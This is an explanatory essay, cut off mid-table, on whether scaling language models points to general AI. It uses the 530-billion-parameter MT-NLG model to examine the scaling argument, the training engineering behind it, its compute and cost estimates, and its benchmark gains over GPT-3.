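# Do the predictable gains from larger language models point to general AI?

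## The 530-billion-parameter model and the argument drawn from it

A language model is a computer program that reads text and estimates how likely each possible next word is. The predictive text on a phone is a small one. A large language model does this with a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values. With enough of them, it can write essays, translate, answer questions and produce computer code, since each of these tasks amounts to continuing a text. In October 2021 Microsoft and the chip-maker NVIDIA announced a model with 530 billion such values, about three times as many as its best-known predecessor. The announcement revived an argument, still going on in 2026, about whether making these models bigger leads to general AI (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), taken here for now to mean a system that matches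 people across most intellectual work.

### The vocabulary, with GPT-3 as the example

The predecessor was GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in May 2020. It has 175 billion *parameters*, adjustable values that start out more or less random and are set during training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and Wikipedia. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next a little more likely. This general first stage of training is called *pretraining*.

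The *loss* is the model's average error in predicting the next token. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed, the loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text. It can't reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The part that no improvement can remove is called the *irreducible loss*. Researchers often convert the loss into *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means roughly the same uncertainty as choosing among 20 equally likely next words. On a standard collection of text older than the modern web, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, compared with 35.8 for the previous best model, which means the loss fell from about 3.6 to 3.0.

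*Training compute* is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the correction. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. For GPT-3, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

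A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. In the LAMBADA benchmark, a model has to supply the last word of a passage and needs the whole passage to get it right. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no solved example in the prompt (*zero-shot*), 72.5% with one (*one-shot*), and 86.4% with several (*few-shot*). The one-shot score may be lower because the model needs more than one example to recognize the format. The model's parameters are the same in all three conditions, so anything it learns from the examples comes from the prompt. This was a large part of why GPT-3 impressed people, since the usual practice until then was to retrain a model on thousands of examples for each new task.

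### What Microsoft and NVIDIA announced

The new model's full name was Megatron-Turing Natural Language Generation 530B, or MT-NLG, after two earlier models, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing NLG. NVIDIA and Microsoft presented it on 11 October 2021 in a joint blog post, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (NVIDIA, 2021). They trained it on 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3, so by the formula above it used about 2.7 times as much compute. Training required a supercomputer, and VentureBeat (2021) put the likely cost in the millions of dollars.

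The model made news for its size, but it was the largest only among *dense* models, which use all their parameters on every token. Its makers claimed the record for a "monolithic" model, their term for a dense one. Other groups had already built *mixture-of-experts* models with more parameters, but such a model uses only some of them on each token, so the total overstates how much arithmetic it does. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) set these models aside in the technical paper that followed, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, on the ground that nobody yet knew whether they got as much out of each parameter.

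It also matters that the companies actually trained the model, because engineers had run bigger configurations before, but only long enough to time the hardware. Mohammad Shoeybi of NVIDIA noted in the documentation of the company's training code that the models in the speed tests were "not trained to convergence", meaning that nobody had trained them long enough to be useful.

MT-NLG's lead over the rest of the field was already shrinking. In *Import AI 270*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2021) reported it alongside Inspur's Yuan 1.0, a Chinese model of the GPT-3 type with 245 billion parameters. MT-NLG was only about twice as large. Clark, who had worked on GPT-3, took the announcement as a sign that the competition to build the largest model was continuing unabated.

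With its extra parameters, MT-NLG set new best results on LAMBADA and on one test of everyday physical reasoning, and its developers reported gains over other dense models on other tests. Some margins were small. Few-shot accuracy on LAMBADA, for example, rose from GPT-3's 86.4% to 87.2%.

### How people read it

Paresh Kharya of NVIDIA and Ali Alvi of Microsoft wrote in the blog post that scaling up models kept improving performance, "with seemingly no end in sight". Others repeated that phrase, but Kharya and Alvi were writing about language tasks, and the post doesn't mention general AI. They were also fairly careful about the model's abilities, saying that it seemed to go beyond memorised arithmetic but was far from numerate, and that the journey was a long one.

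On a web forum where people follow AI news closely, readers drew their own conclusions about general AI, and they disagreed. One was optimistic that it would arrive by the end of the decade but gave no argument. Another thought language models were unlikely to get there, because growth in model size was slowing and the known relation between size and performance pointed to steady, fairly slow progress. If each tenfold increase in scale cuts the loss by the same fraction, then even exponential growth in scale lowers the loss steadily, without a sudden leap.

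Growth in model size may have been slowing by the time of MT-NLG. Brown and colleagues trace the size of leading dense models from 100 million parameters through 1.5 billion and 17 billion to GPT-3's 175 billion. Size grew about thirteenfold a year on average from the first of these models, in June 2018, to MT-NLG, but only a little over twofold a year in the more than sixteen months between GPT-3 and MT-NLG. Some forum readers objected that GPT-3 had been an unusually big jump, so anything after it would look like a slowdown. Others replied that MT-NLG fell short even of the trend before GPT-3. One data point could not settle this, and parameter counts turned out to be a poor basis for predictions anyway, since data and compute matter as well.

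A third reading, proposed by a self-described amateur, was that MT-NLG was mostly a hardware showcase. In his view, little about the model was new apart from its size. NVIDIA showed that its machines could train enormous networks, and Microsoft got a modestly better language model. Some evidence supports this reading. Microsoft published the same announcement with a slightly different opening, which gave the purpose of the collaboration as parallelizing and optimizing the training of very large models. A month later, NVIDIA was offering businesses its Megatron training framework and model, and one analyst declared that the company had completed its change from a seller of graphics chips into a provider of whole computing platforms (AIwire, 2021). But a commercial motive only explains why the companies built the model and has no bearing on whether larger models will keep getting better.

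The sharpest published criticism came from Julien Simon in *Large Language Models*, written for Hugging Face, a company that distributes pretrained models. He admired the engineering but thought the "relatively small" benchmark improvement did not justify the added cost, complexity and carbon footprint. He compared the growth in model size to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and expected it to reach diminishing returns too. He advised adapting a small pretrained model instead, and pointed to T0, which beat GPT-3 on many tasks despite being sixteen times smaller. He also recommended some of his own company's tools for the purpose. Simon's complaint is about value for money, so someone could accept all of it and still believe that a big enough model would be generally intelligent, though extremely expensive. The T0 example is a stronger challenge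 to that belief, because it suggests that some of the gains from size were available by other means.

VentureBeat also quoted an earlier interview with Maria Antoniak, a language researcher at Cornell University. She said large models do well on the field's benchmarks, but the tasks in them are highly structured and have weaknesses. Whether those tasks can lead to any true understanding of language is, she said, "up for debate".

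### Five premises, two conclusions

These people were mostly not contradicting one another. They were talking about different steps of an argument that hardly anyone wrote out in full. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The loss falls predictably as models, data and compute grow.
2. A falling loss brings predictably better scores on tasks.
3. Better scores reflect more general ability, and not just skill at the tests.
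4. Scale can keep growing.
5. General AI needs nothing that more scale does not supply.

In 2021, the claim about the loss was the best supported. OpenAI had trained eight models for the GPT-3 paper, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on the same number of tokens. Brown and colleagues found that the loss stayed very close to the curve predicted from earlier and smaller models as compute increased another hundredfold.

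Task scores were less regular. They rose fairly smoothly on many tasks but not all, and even the full-sized GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. People also drew opposite conclusions from similar numbers. Before GPT-3, critics had noted that doubling model size raised scores on LAMBADA by just 1.5 points, and they concluded that growth by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. Brown and colleagues answered with GPT-3's zero-shot gain of about 8 points on the same test and called the path promising. But GPT-3 was ten times the size of the previous record-holder, so its gain comes to roughly 2.4 points per doubling, which is better than 1.5 but not dramatically so. Much of the disagreement was over whether such a rate justifies the cost of larger models.

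Antoniak doubts the step from scores to general ability. Brown and colleagues also urge caution about that step in the GPT-3 paper, warning that when a model has been specially trained for a benchmark, even a nominally human-level score may exaggerate how well it does the underlying task. Kharya and Alvi were confident that models could keep growing. They wrote that the best supercomputers of the day could already train models with trillions of parameters in a reasonable time.

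If the loss keeps falling, scores keep rising, the scores reflect real ability, and money and hardware remain available, then language models will keep getting more capable. This is the weak conclusion, and it is substantial, but it leaves open how far the improvement goes. A model could get better every year at everything a person can put into a prompt and still lack, say, the ability to learn a job over several months as a new employee does. If more of the same training never produces that ability, models will keep improving without becoming general AI. The strong conclusion, that scaling reaches general AI, also requires the fifth premise, that scaling leaves no such ability missing.

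Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, doubted that premise in print, which counts somewhat against the strong conclusion. They wrote that scaling up pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits" and would probably need to be combined with a different approach. They gave several reasons. The training objective treats every token as equally important. A useful assistant has to pursue goals, which may not be the same as predicting text. A model trained only on text has no experience of video or the physical world, and it needs far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. They suggested learning the objective from human judgments, adding images, and using *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. They concluded that very large models might be "an important ingredient" of general language systems.

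These remedies make the fifth premise ambiguous, because developers can scale up reinforcement learning too. In 2021, nearly everyone used "scale" to mean more parameters, text and compute in pretraining, and in that sense the premise is bold. The premise is much easier to believe if "scale" includes more compute spent on any method that anyone may yet invent, but then a record parameter count is no longer much evidence for it.

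The strong conclusion also requires a stronger version of the fourth premise than the weak one does. Progress can continue if scale keeps growing for a while, but it will reach general AI only if scale grows far enough, and nobody knew how far that was. The forum readers argued about this too, and their guesses differed by a factor of about a hundred. One held that the human brain uses at least a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3, so much more was probably necessary. Another answered that the method for training neural networks may be much more efficient than whatever the brain does, which would close most of the gap, and that what GPT-3 lacked was better training data and the algorithms to generate it.

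## How a model of 530 billion parameters was trained, and what it cost

The fourth premise, that scale can keep growing, depends on whether a bigger model fits on existing machines, how long it takes to train, and who can pay. MT-NLG is a good case to examine because its developers published most of the engineering details. They used Selene, an NVIDIA supercomputer of 560 servers with eight graphics processors (GPUs) in each. The GPU was the A100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory and a theoretical peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, or 312 trillion operations per second. A single A100 could not have held the model in memory, and even at its peak speed it would have needed about 87 years to do the training computation, by the 6 × N × D formula.

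### Fitting the model into memory

A training program must store much more than the parameters. Smith and colleagues count 20 bytes for each parameter. Six bytes hold the parameter itself, in a two-byte version for fast arithmetic and a four-byte version for precise updates. Six more hold two-byte and four-byte versions of its *gradient*, which measures how the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly. The last eight hold two running averages of past gradients, which the updating procedure, Adam, uses to set the size of each change. For 530 billion parameters this comes to 10.6 terabytes, the entire memory of 133 A100s, before the model has processed any text.

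Processing the text takes up more memory. MT-NLG has 105 layers, and each layer passes 20,480 numbers per token to the next. These numbers and the other results calculated within each layer are called *activations*, and the program uses them again when it works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients. The model reads text in sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the program updates the parameters after each *batch* of 1,920 sequences, or about 3.9 million tokens. Storing every activation would have taken too much memory, so the engineers kept only the numbers passed between layers and recomputed the rest when needed. At two bytes each, the stored numbers for one batch still come to 1,920 × 105 × 2,048 × 20,480 × 2 bytes, or 16.9 terabytes.

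A technique called *gradient accumulation* greatly reduces the memory needed for activations. The program splits the batch into *micro-batches*, runs them through the model one after another, and adds up their gradients. It updates the parameters only after the last one. Once it has the gradient for a micro-batch, it can discard that micro-batch's activations. With one sequence per micro-batch, the activations take up 8.8 gigabytes instead of 16.9 terabytes, and the update is unchanged. But the technique doesn't reduce the other 10.6 terabytes, so the engineers also had to divide the model among many GPUs.

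### Dividing the work

The easiest way to use many GPUs is *data parallelism*. Each GPU keeps a complete copy of the model and processes part of the batch, and the GPUs combine their gradients to keep the copies identical. This speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs. The batch size also limits how many GPUs are useful. With 4,000 GPUs and a batch of 4,000 sequences, each GPU gets only one sequence, which is too little work for good efficiency. A much larger batch would give each GPU more work but can make the model worse.

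Microsoft's DeepSpeed software includes a partial remedy called ZeRO, which spreads the stored data over the workers instead of repeating it on each. The workers then have to fetch the missing pieces over the network. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) found that their own combination of methods ran 70% faster than one version of ZeRO on models of 175 billion and 530 billion parameters. They were testing a rival to their own software, but heavy network traffic is a plausible reason for the difference.

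*Tensor parallelism* divides the arithmetic inside each layer. One part of a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a curved function called GeLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. To split this work between two GPUs, the engineers cut A into left and right halves, A₁ and A₂, and B into top and bottom halves, B₁ and B₂. One GPU computes GeLU(XA₁)B₁, the other computes GeLU(XA₂)B₂, and their sum is the full answer. If the engineers cut A into top and bottom halves instead, the GPUs would have to add their partial results before applying GeLU, because applying it to each partial result and then adding would give a different answer.

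Tensor parallelism saves memory in proportion to the number of GPUs, but it needs a lot of communication, because every layer requires two exchanges among all the GPUs in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The links inside a server are fast enough for this, but the network between servers is too slow. Cutting the matrices into smaller pieces also leaves each GPU with multiplications too small to do efficiently. According to Narayanan and colleagues, tensor parallelism alone works well for models of up to about 20 billion parameters on servers like Selene's.

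*Pipeline parallelism* gives each server a different set of layers, called a stage. A micro-batch passes from stage to stage, so the servers only have to exchange the activations at the boundaries, which is much less traffic. The drawback is idle time. When a batch begins, the last stage has to wait for the first micro-batch to reach it, and when the batch ends, the early stages run out of work. Suppose each stage takes one unit of time per micro-batch. With MB micro-batches and PP stages, every stage has MB units of work to do, but the whole batch takes MB + PP − 1 units, because the last stage starts PP − 1 units late. The share of time spent working is therefore

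efficiency = MB / (MB + PP − 1).

Using many micro-batches keeps the share of idle time small, but each stage must then store activations for several of them at once. The developers had each stage alternate between one forward and one backward step, which limits the number of unfinished micro-batches to the number of stages, however large the batch is.

MT-NLG combined all three methods. Eight GPUs in one server split the computation for each layer, and 35 servers formed the pipeline, with three of the 105 layers on each. One copy of the model occupied 8 × 35 = 280 GPUs. The 10.6 terabytes came to about 38 gigabytes per GPU, a little under half its memory, which left room for activations. Data parallelism then added copies of the model on more of the supercomputer's GPUs.

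Smith and colleagues timed the system at three sizes, always with 1,920 sequences per batch. The last column below gives the efficiency calculated from the pipeline formula, assuming one sequence per micro-batch. For example, with eight copies, each copy gets 240 sequences, so the efficiency is 240 / (240 + 35 − 1), or 88%.

| Servers | GPUs | Copies of the model | Seconds per batch | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Pipeline efficiency |
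|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 2,240 | 8 | 60.1 | 126 | 88% |
| 350 | 2,800 | 10 | 50.2 | 121 | 85% |
| 420 | 3,360 | 12 | 44.4 | 113 | 82% |

Using 50% more GPUs cut the time per batch by 26%, whereas perfect scaling would have cut it by 33%. Output per GPU fell by 10%. The formula accounts for more than half of that fall, because each copy of the model has fewer sequences to keep its pipeline full. Extra communication probably explains much of the rest. A developer can therefore finish sooner by adding GPUs, but pays more for the same amount of training.

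Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed, even on a fast network. To shorten the idle time, they also tested giving each server several separate groups of layers, such as layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of 1 to 4. With v groups per server, the idle time falls by a factor of v, but the traffic between stages grows by the same factor.

MT-NLG trained more slowly than a model of the same size in NVIDIA's speed tests. NVIDIA's post *Scaling Language Model Training to a Trillion Parameters Using Megatron* reports that a 530-billion-parameter configuration reached 163 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 2,520 GPUs. MT-NLG reached at most 126. The speed test used the grouped schedule and a larger batch, which both reduce idle time, but they can explain only part of the gap, because removing all of MT-NLG's idle time would have raised its speed to only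 about 144. NVIDIA estimated that training a trillion-parameter model would take 84 days on 3,072 GPUs. At MT-NLG's speed, it would take about 109 days.

### The text, and keeping the training stable

The training text came from 15 collections totalling 339 billion tokens, and the developers trained the model on 270 billion. They went through Wikipedia about three times but used only a fifth of the computer code. Much of the text came from two snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Only about a quarter of those documents were in English with usable text, and a filter trained to recognise well-written pages then discarded roughly 80% of what remained. The developers also removed near-duplicates and looked for passages that matched the benchmarks, since a model can score well on a test if its training text included the answers. Of 320 million documents, they deleted 1,109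 for this reason and cut matching passages from about 36,000 others.

Smith and colleagues call stability a fundamental challenge for models of this size. The loss can jump suddenly during training or never come down properly. They found that three groups of settings mattered most.

The *learning rate* scales the size of every parameter change, and a high rate made the model less stable. To choose a rate, the developers plotted those used for GPT-3 and its smaller versions against model size and extended the trend to 530 billion parameters, which gave 5 × 10⁻⁵. They gradually raised the rate to that value over the first billion tokens, then slowly lowered it.

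The random starting values of the parameters mattered too. A layer adds up thousands of products, so starting values that are slightly too large can produce enormous outputs. The developers set the spread (standard deviation) of the starting values to about √(1/(3H)), or 0.004, where H is the number of values passed between layers, 20,480. With a larger spread, the training failed to converge.

They also lowered β₂, a parameter of the updating procedure Adam, from 0.99 to 0.95. One of Adam's running averages tracks the typical size of recent gradients, and β₂ sets how many updates that average covers. The change shortened it from roughly the last 100 updates to the last 20. Adam then adapted faster when gradients suddenly grew, and the loss spiked less often. As a further precaution, they capped the overall size of the gradient at each update.

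Finally, the developers began with batches of 32 sequences and increased the size in steps of 32 over the first 12 billion tokens. Small batches use a pipeline inefficiently. With eight copies of the model, a batch of 32 gives each copy four sequences, so the formula gives an efficiency of 4/38, or about 11%. But the smallest batches made up a small part of the training. If the developers used eight copies throughout and the same number of tokens for each batch size, the gradual start added only about a day.

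The precautions worked, and the loss on text set aside for checking fell from 3.15 after the first billion tokens to 2.31 after 12 billion and 1.85 at the end. But finding out that training fails to converge with a wider spread of starting values requires a run that fails, and the time spent on such runs isn't included in any count of the final run's time.

### Counting the arithmetic

The 6 × N × D formula gives 6 × 530 billion × 270 billion, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The forum reader who called MT-NLG a hardware showcase instead multiplied 2,240 GPUs by 126 teraFLOP/s and by 60.1 seconds, which gives 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per batch. He then multiplied by about 69,000 batches to get 1.17 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 36% more than the formula gives.

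Both figures are valid, but they count different work. The formula counts the forward pass once, at two operations per parameter per token. To save memory, the developers discarded most activations and recomputed them, which required a second forward pass. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) notes that full recomputation doubles the forward-pass time. The second pass adds two operations per parameter per token, for a total of 8 × N × D, or 1.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP. NVIDIA included the recomputed work when it reported speeds in its own tests, and MT-NLG's numbers fit the same convention. The remaining difference of about 2% probably comes from comparing tokens with one another, which does not depend directly on the number of parameters.

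The smaller figure is the right one for comparing models because it leaves out recomputation, which repeats earlier calculations and adds nothing to what the model learns. The forum reader compared his total, which included recomputation, with the published figure for GPT-3, which did not. He found that MT-NLG had used 3.7 times as much compute and tentatively concluded that compute was growing slightly faster than model size. If recomputation is left out for both models, the ratio is only 2.7, slightly less than the growth in parameters.

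The distinction also changes how efficient the run looks. At 126 teraFLOP/s, each GPU was doing 40% of the arithmetic it could do in theory. Not counting the repeated work, the figure is about 93 teraFLOP/s, or 30%.

### How long it took

Training on 270 billion tokens, at 3.9 million tokens per batch, takes about 68,700 batches. On 280 servers, each batch takes 60.1 seconds, so all of them take 48 days and 2.6 million GPU-hours. On 420 servers, they take 35 days but 2.8 million GPU-hours. Both results are minimums because they leave out the small early batches, breakdowns and restarts.

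The real run took longer. Rajbhandari, Li and colleagues (2022), several of whom had worked on MT-NLG, report in *DeepSpeed-MoE* that it took around three months on more than 2,000 A100s and used more than 3 million GPU-hours. These figures are only roughly consistent. On 2,240 GPUs, 3 million GPU-hours is 56 days of continuous work, while three months of continuous work would be 4.8 million GPU-hours. Either the GPUs were idle for part of the time, or the total was well over 3 million.

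The number of GPUs isn't certain either. According to the summary of a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference series, the speaker's team trained the model on a machine with over 3,000 A100s. Smith and colleagues timed the system with 2,240, 2,800 and 3,360 GPUs but did not say which number they used for the full run, and they may have changed it during training. The best guess seems to be a total somewhat above 3 million GPU-hours.

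### What it cost

Published figures for the cost of MT-NLG range from about $2 million to nearly $100 million, mostly because people measured different things.

The highest figure is Julien Simon's. He started from a price of $199,000 per server, added networking and hosting, and wrote that repeating the experiment would cost close to $100 million. At $199,000 each, 280 servers cost $56 million and 420 cost $84 million, so his total is consistent with the larger machine with its network included. His figure is the cost of owning the hardware, which can be used for other work after the training run.

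The cost of the *run* is the part of the hardware's value that the training uses up, plus electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, calculate it from the rate at which hardware loses value as better chips appear, which they put at about 28% in the first year. Their approximation is

run cost ≈ value per GPU × (GPU-hours / 8,760) × 0.32,

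where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the rate of loss per year. Simon's server price comes to about $24,900 per GPU, or $30,600 with the 23% that Cottier and colleagues add for networking. For 2.6 million GPU-hours, the formula then gives about $2.9 million, or less if the hardware was no longer new.

Electricity adds little to the cost. Simon gives a maximum of 6.5 kilowatts per server, so 280 servers running for 48 days would use at most about 2,100 megawatt-hours. At 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average American price at the time, that's about $270,000 before cooling.

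Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing and cost of AI models, lists the run at $4 million in its current table. It uses the same approach as Cottier and colleagues, most of whom worked there. Epoch AI's older *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gave a lower estimate, which assumed that hardware lasts two years and runs at 35% of its peak, and ignored electricity and networking. Stanford University's AI Index instead estimated what the same computing would cost to rent from a cloud company. Its 2024 figures, as reproduced in Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time*, are the highest of the estimates for the run.

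| Estimate of the final run | What it counts | GPT-3 | MT-NLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2023), average GPU prices | GPUs only | $0.7 million | $2.1 million |
| Epoch AI (2023), prices of the GPUs used | GPUs only | $1.1 million | $3.0 million |
| Epoch AI, current table | Hardware, networking and electricity | $2 million | $4 million |
| AI Index (2024), from Voronoi | Cloud rental | $4.3 million | $6.4 million |

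Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as their own on average, and they expect such estimates to be too high for developers who own their machines. NVIDIA owned Selene and made its GPUs, so even the ordinary purchase price probably overstates what it paid. The press estimate of "millions of dollars" was therefore right about the run. Simon's figure is about 25 times Epoch AI's, which is a normal ratio. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million for the run and $800 million for the hardware, a ratio of 20.

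The cost of owning the supercomputer still limits who can take part, because someone has to buy the machine before anyone can use it for two months, and few organisations can afford to. Simon reasonably doubts that many companies have a use for such an investment. But his number is far too high as an estimate of what Microsoft and NVIDIA spent to get this one model.

Neither figure covers the full cost of developing a model. Developers also run experiments, test settings and make failed attempts before the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. In four models they studied in detail, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost. If the same ranges apply to MT-NLG, which wasn't one of the four, a $4 million run implies a project of roughly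 $7 million to $31 million. That estimate leaves out the data-centre building, the people who maintain it and any payment for training text. Using the finished model also costs money. Its parameters alone fill more than a terabyte at two bytes each, so it needs at least 14 A100s to answer even one question.

### GPT-3, and what changed afterwards

All four estimates of the run's cost make MT-NLG between 1.5 and 3 times as expensive as GPT-3, for 2.7 times the compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s, the generation of NVIDIA GPUs before the A100s used for MT-NLG. NVIDIA calculated that 1,024 A100s could train a model of GPT-3's size in just over a month, or about 0.8 million GPU-hours. MT-NLG took at least three times as many GPU-hours on the same type of chip. Its cost was roughly what the extra compute would suggest, with no sign that engineering at this scale had become disproportionately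 difficult.

The repeated forward pass was an obvious target for improving on 30% useful work. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), a follow-up from NVIDIA, describes *selective* recomputation, in which the program discards only the activations that take up a lot of memory but need little computation to recalculate. In the follow-up's test with a 530-billion-parameter model, going from 280 GPUs to 2,240 lengthened each step only from 37.8 to 39.2 seconds. The batch grew along with the number of GPUs, so every pipeline stayed full, and the times are not directly comparable with MT-NLG's.

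Meta trained LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from 2023, more efficiently than MT-NLG on the same type of GPU. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) puts the useful work in LLaMA's training at 49% of the GPUs' theoretical peak. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 21 days with 2,048 GPUs. By the 6 × N × D formula, that is nearly two-thirds of MT-NLG's compute in about 40% of the GPU-hours. Part of the gain comes from LLaMA's smaller size, since a model that fits on fewer GPUs needs less communication between them. These figures don't show whether training on so much text was also a better use of compute than adding so many parameters.

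Another option was to replace dense models with mixture-of-experts models. Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed this because, they argued, a dense model three to five times the size of MT-NLG could not be trained in a reasonable time. They used the MT-NLG data to train a mixture-of-experts model that had 52 billion parameters but did only about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model of 1.3 billion. Its loss and its scores on six tasks matched those of a dense model of 6.7 billion, with a fifth of the training compute. It needed more memory, however, because it had about eight times as many parameters. The largest dense model in their comparisons was about one-eightieth the size of MT-NLG, so the saving at full scale was an extrapolation.

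Engineering gains like these could make the same GPUs at most about 3.4 times as productive, because they started at 30% useful work. Yet Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 3.1 of 2024, a dense model with fewer parameters than MT-NLG, at 44 times the compute and about 12 times the cost. On those figures, a dollar bought about 3.5 times as much training as it had in 2021, and the rest of the increase came from spending more. Even the 3.5 is uncertain, because in the same table Meta's copy of GPT-3, published seven months after MT-NLG, cost only about a third as much per unit of compute. Both models were trained on the same type of GPU, so either MT-NLG was unusually expensive or the estimates are rough.

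## What the extra parameters gained on benchmarks

Microsoft and NVIDIA trained their model with 2.7 times the compute of GPT-3, and it scored higher on every test where they compared the two, though usually not by much. Smith and colleagues used eight tests, and the table gives the few-shot results as percentages of correct answers. "Guessing" is the score that random answers would get. "Specialist" is the score of a leading *fine-tuned* model, which its developers retrained on many solved examples of the task being tested.

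| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | GPT-3 | MT-NLG | Gain | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | near 0 | 86.40 | 87.15 | 0.75 | none listed |
| RACE-h | Answer multiple-choice questions from high-school English exams | 25 | 46.80 | 47.94 | 1.14 | 91.40 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a Wikipedia paragraph | 50 | 77.50 | 84.83 | 7.33 | 91.40 |
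| Winogrande | Work out which of two nouns a pronoun stands for | 50 | 77.70 | 78.85 | 1.15 | 91.28 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest next step in an everyday activity | 25 | 79.30 | 82.42 | 3.12 | 93.90 |
| PIQA | Pick the better of two ways to do a practical task | 50 | 82.30 | 83.19 | 0.89 | 90.10 |
| ANLI (round 2) | Judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 33 | 34.00 | 39.60 | 5.60 | 51.40 |
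| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 50 | 55.30 | 58.46 | 3.16 | 77.90 |

Six of the eight gains are between about 1 and 3 points. The two larger gains are on BoolQ and ANLI. GPT-3 already did fairly well on BoolQ, and MT-NLG made a third fewer errors. On ANLI, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its eight versions scored between 31.4% and 35.7%, and the smallest scored highest. MT-NLG did clearly better than guessing but still got 60% of the questions wrong.

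The specialist models beat MT-NLG on all seven tests that had a specialist result, by margins from 6.6 points on BoolQ to 43 on RACE-h, and all of them were smaller. Anyone who needed the best result on one of these tasks was better off adapting a smaller model, as Simon advised. But each specialist had been trained for its own test, while MT-NLG did all eight with the same parameters and a few examples in the prompt. That breadth matters more to the argument about general AI than the top score on any single test.

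### How much of the gain is real

Some of these margins could be due to chance. If a model answers n questions and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Brown and colleagues put this at 1.2 points for the third round of ANLI, which has 1,500 questions, so a one-point lead on a test of that size is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The WiC result is especially weak. GPT-3's 55.3% comes from the development set, the questions whose answers researchers can see. On the hidden test set it got 49.4%, no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question, so they may have chosen one that happened to suit the development set. MT-NLG's score is also from the development set, according to NVIDIA's blog post, and its lead over GPT-3 of about 3 points is only half the difference between GPT-3's two scores.

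Two of the zero-shot gains are much larger than any in the table, but they mostly come from the format of the test. On BoolQ, MT-NLG led GPT-3 by 17.7 points with no example in the prompt. One example raised GPT-3 from 60.5% to 76.7% and cut the lead to 5.8 points. A single example can't teach a model to understand paragraphs, so it probably just showed GPT-3 what kind of answer was wanted. On WiC, MT-NLG scored 48.6% zero-shot and GPT-3 scored zero. Since guessing gets half the answers right, GPT-3's zero must come from the way OpenAI ran the test.

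Still, MT-NLG was ahead on all eight tests in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot conditions. The 24 results aren't independent, but luck is unlikely to explain such a consistent lead. If anything, the comparison favoured GPT-3, because Smith and colleagues used the numbers of examples that OpenAI had chosen for GPT-3 and didn't look for the best numbers for their own model.

### Why two models do not make a trend

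MT-NLG was better than GPT-3, but the two models differed in training text and prompts as well as size. Common Crawl supplied 60% of GPT-3's training text and 38% of MT-NLG's, which also included collections of news articles, medical abstracts and posts from question-and-answer sites. Wikipedia, the source of BoolQ's paragraphs, made up 4.8% of MT-NLG's text and 3% of GPT-3's, which might explain part of the gain on BoolQ, the largest in the table. Brown and colleagues say a bug left some test material in GPT-3's training text, which would favour GPT-3. Some prompts also differed. For WiC, MT-NLG's developers labelled the two sentences "Sentence 1" and "Sentence 2", and OpenAI didn't.

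NVIDIA drew a conclusion about size anyway. The blog post presents higher scores from fewer tokens as a sign that larger models learn faster. That may be true, but MT-NLG had only 10% fewer tokens than GPT-3, and the text itself had changed. (DeepMind's later Chinchilla model suggested that both had trained on far too little text for their size.)

The smaller versions of GPT-3 give a better idea of how much improvement to expect from size, because they were all trained on the same data. Going from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion is 3.75 doublings, and going on to 530 billion is another 1.6. If each doubling raised accuracy by the same number of points, MT-NLG's gain over GPT-3 should be 43% (1.6/3.75) of the gain from the earlier step. The table shows this comparison for five of the tests, using few-shot scores.

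| Test | GPT-3, 13 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Expected gain at 530 billion | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 71.3 | 79.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| LAMBADA | 81.3 | 86.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
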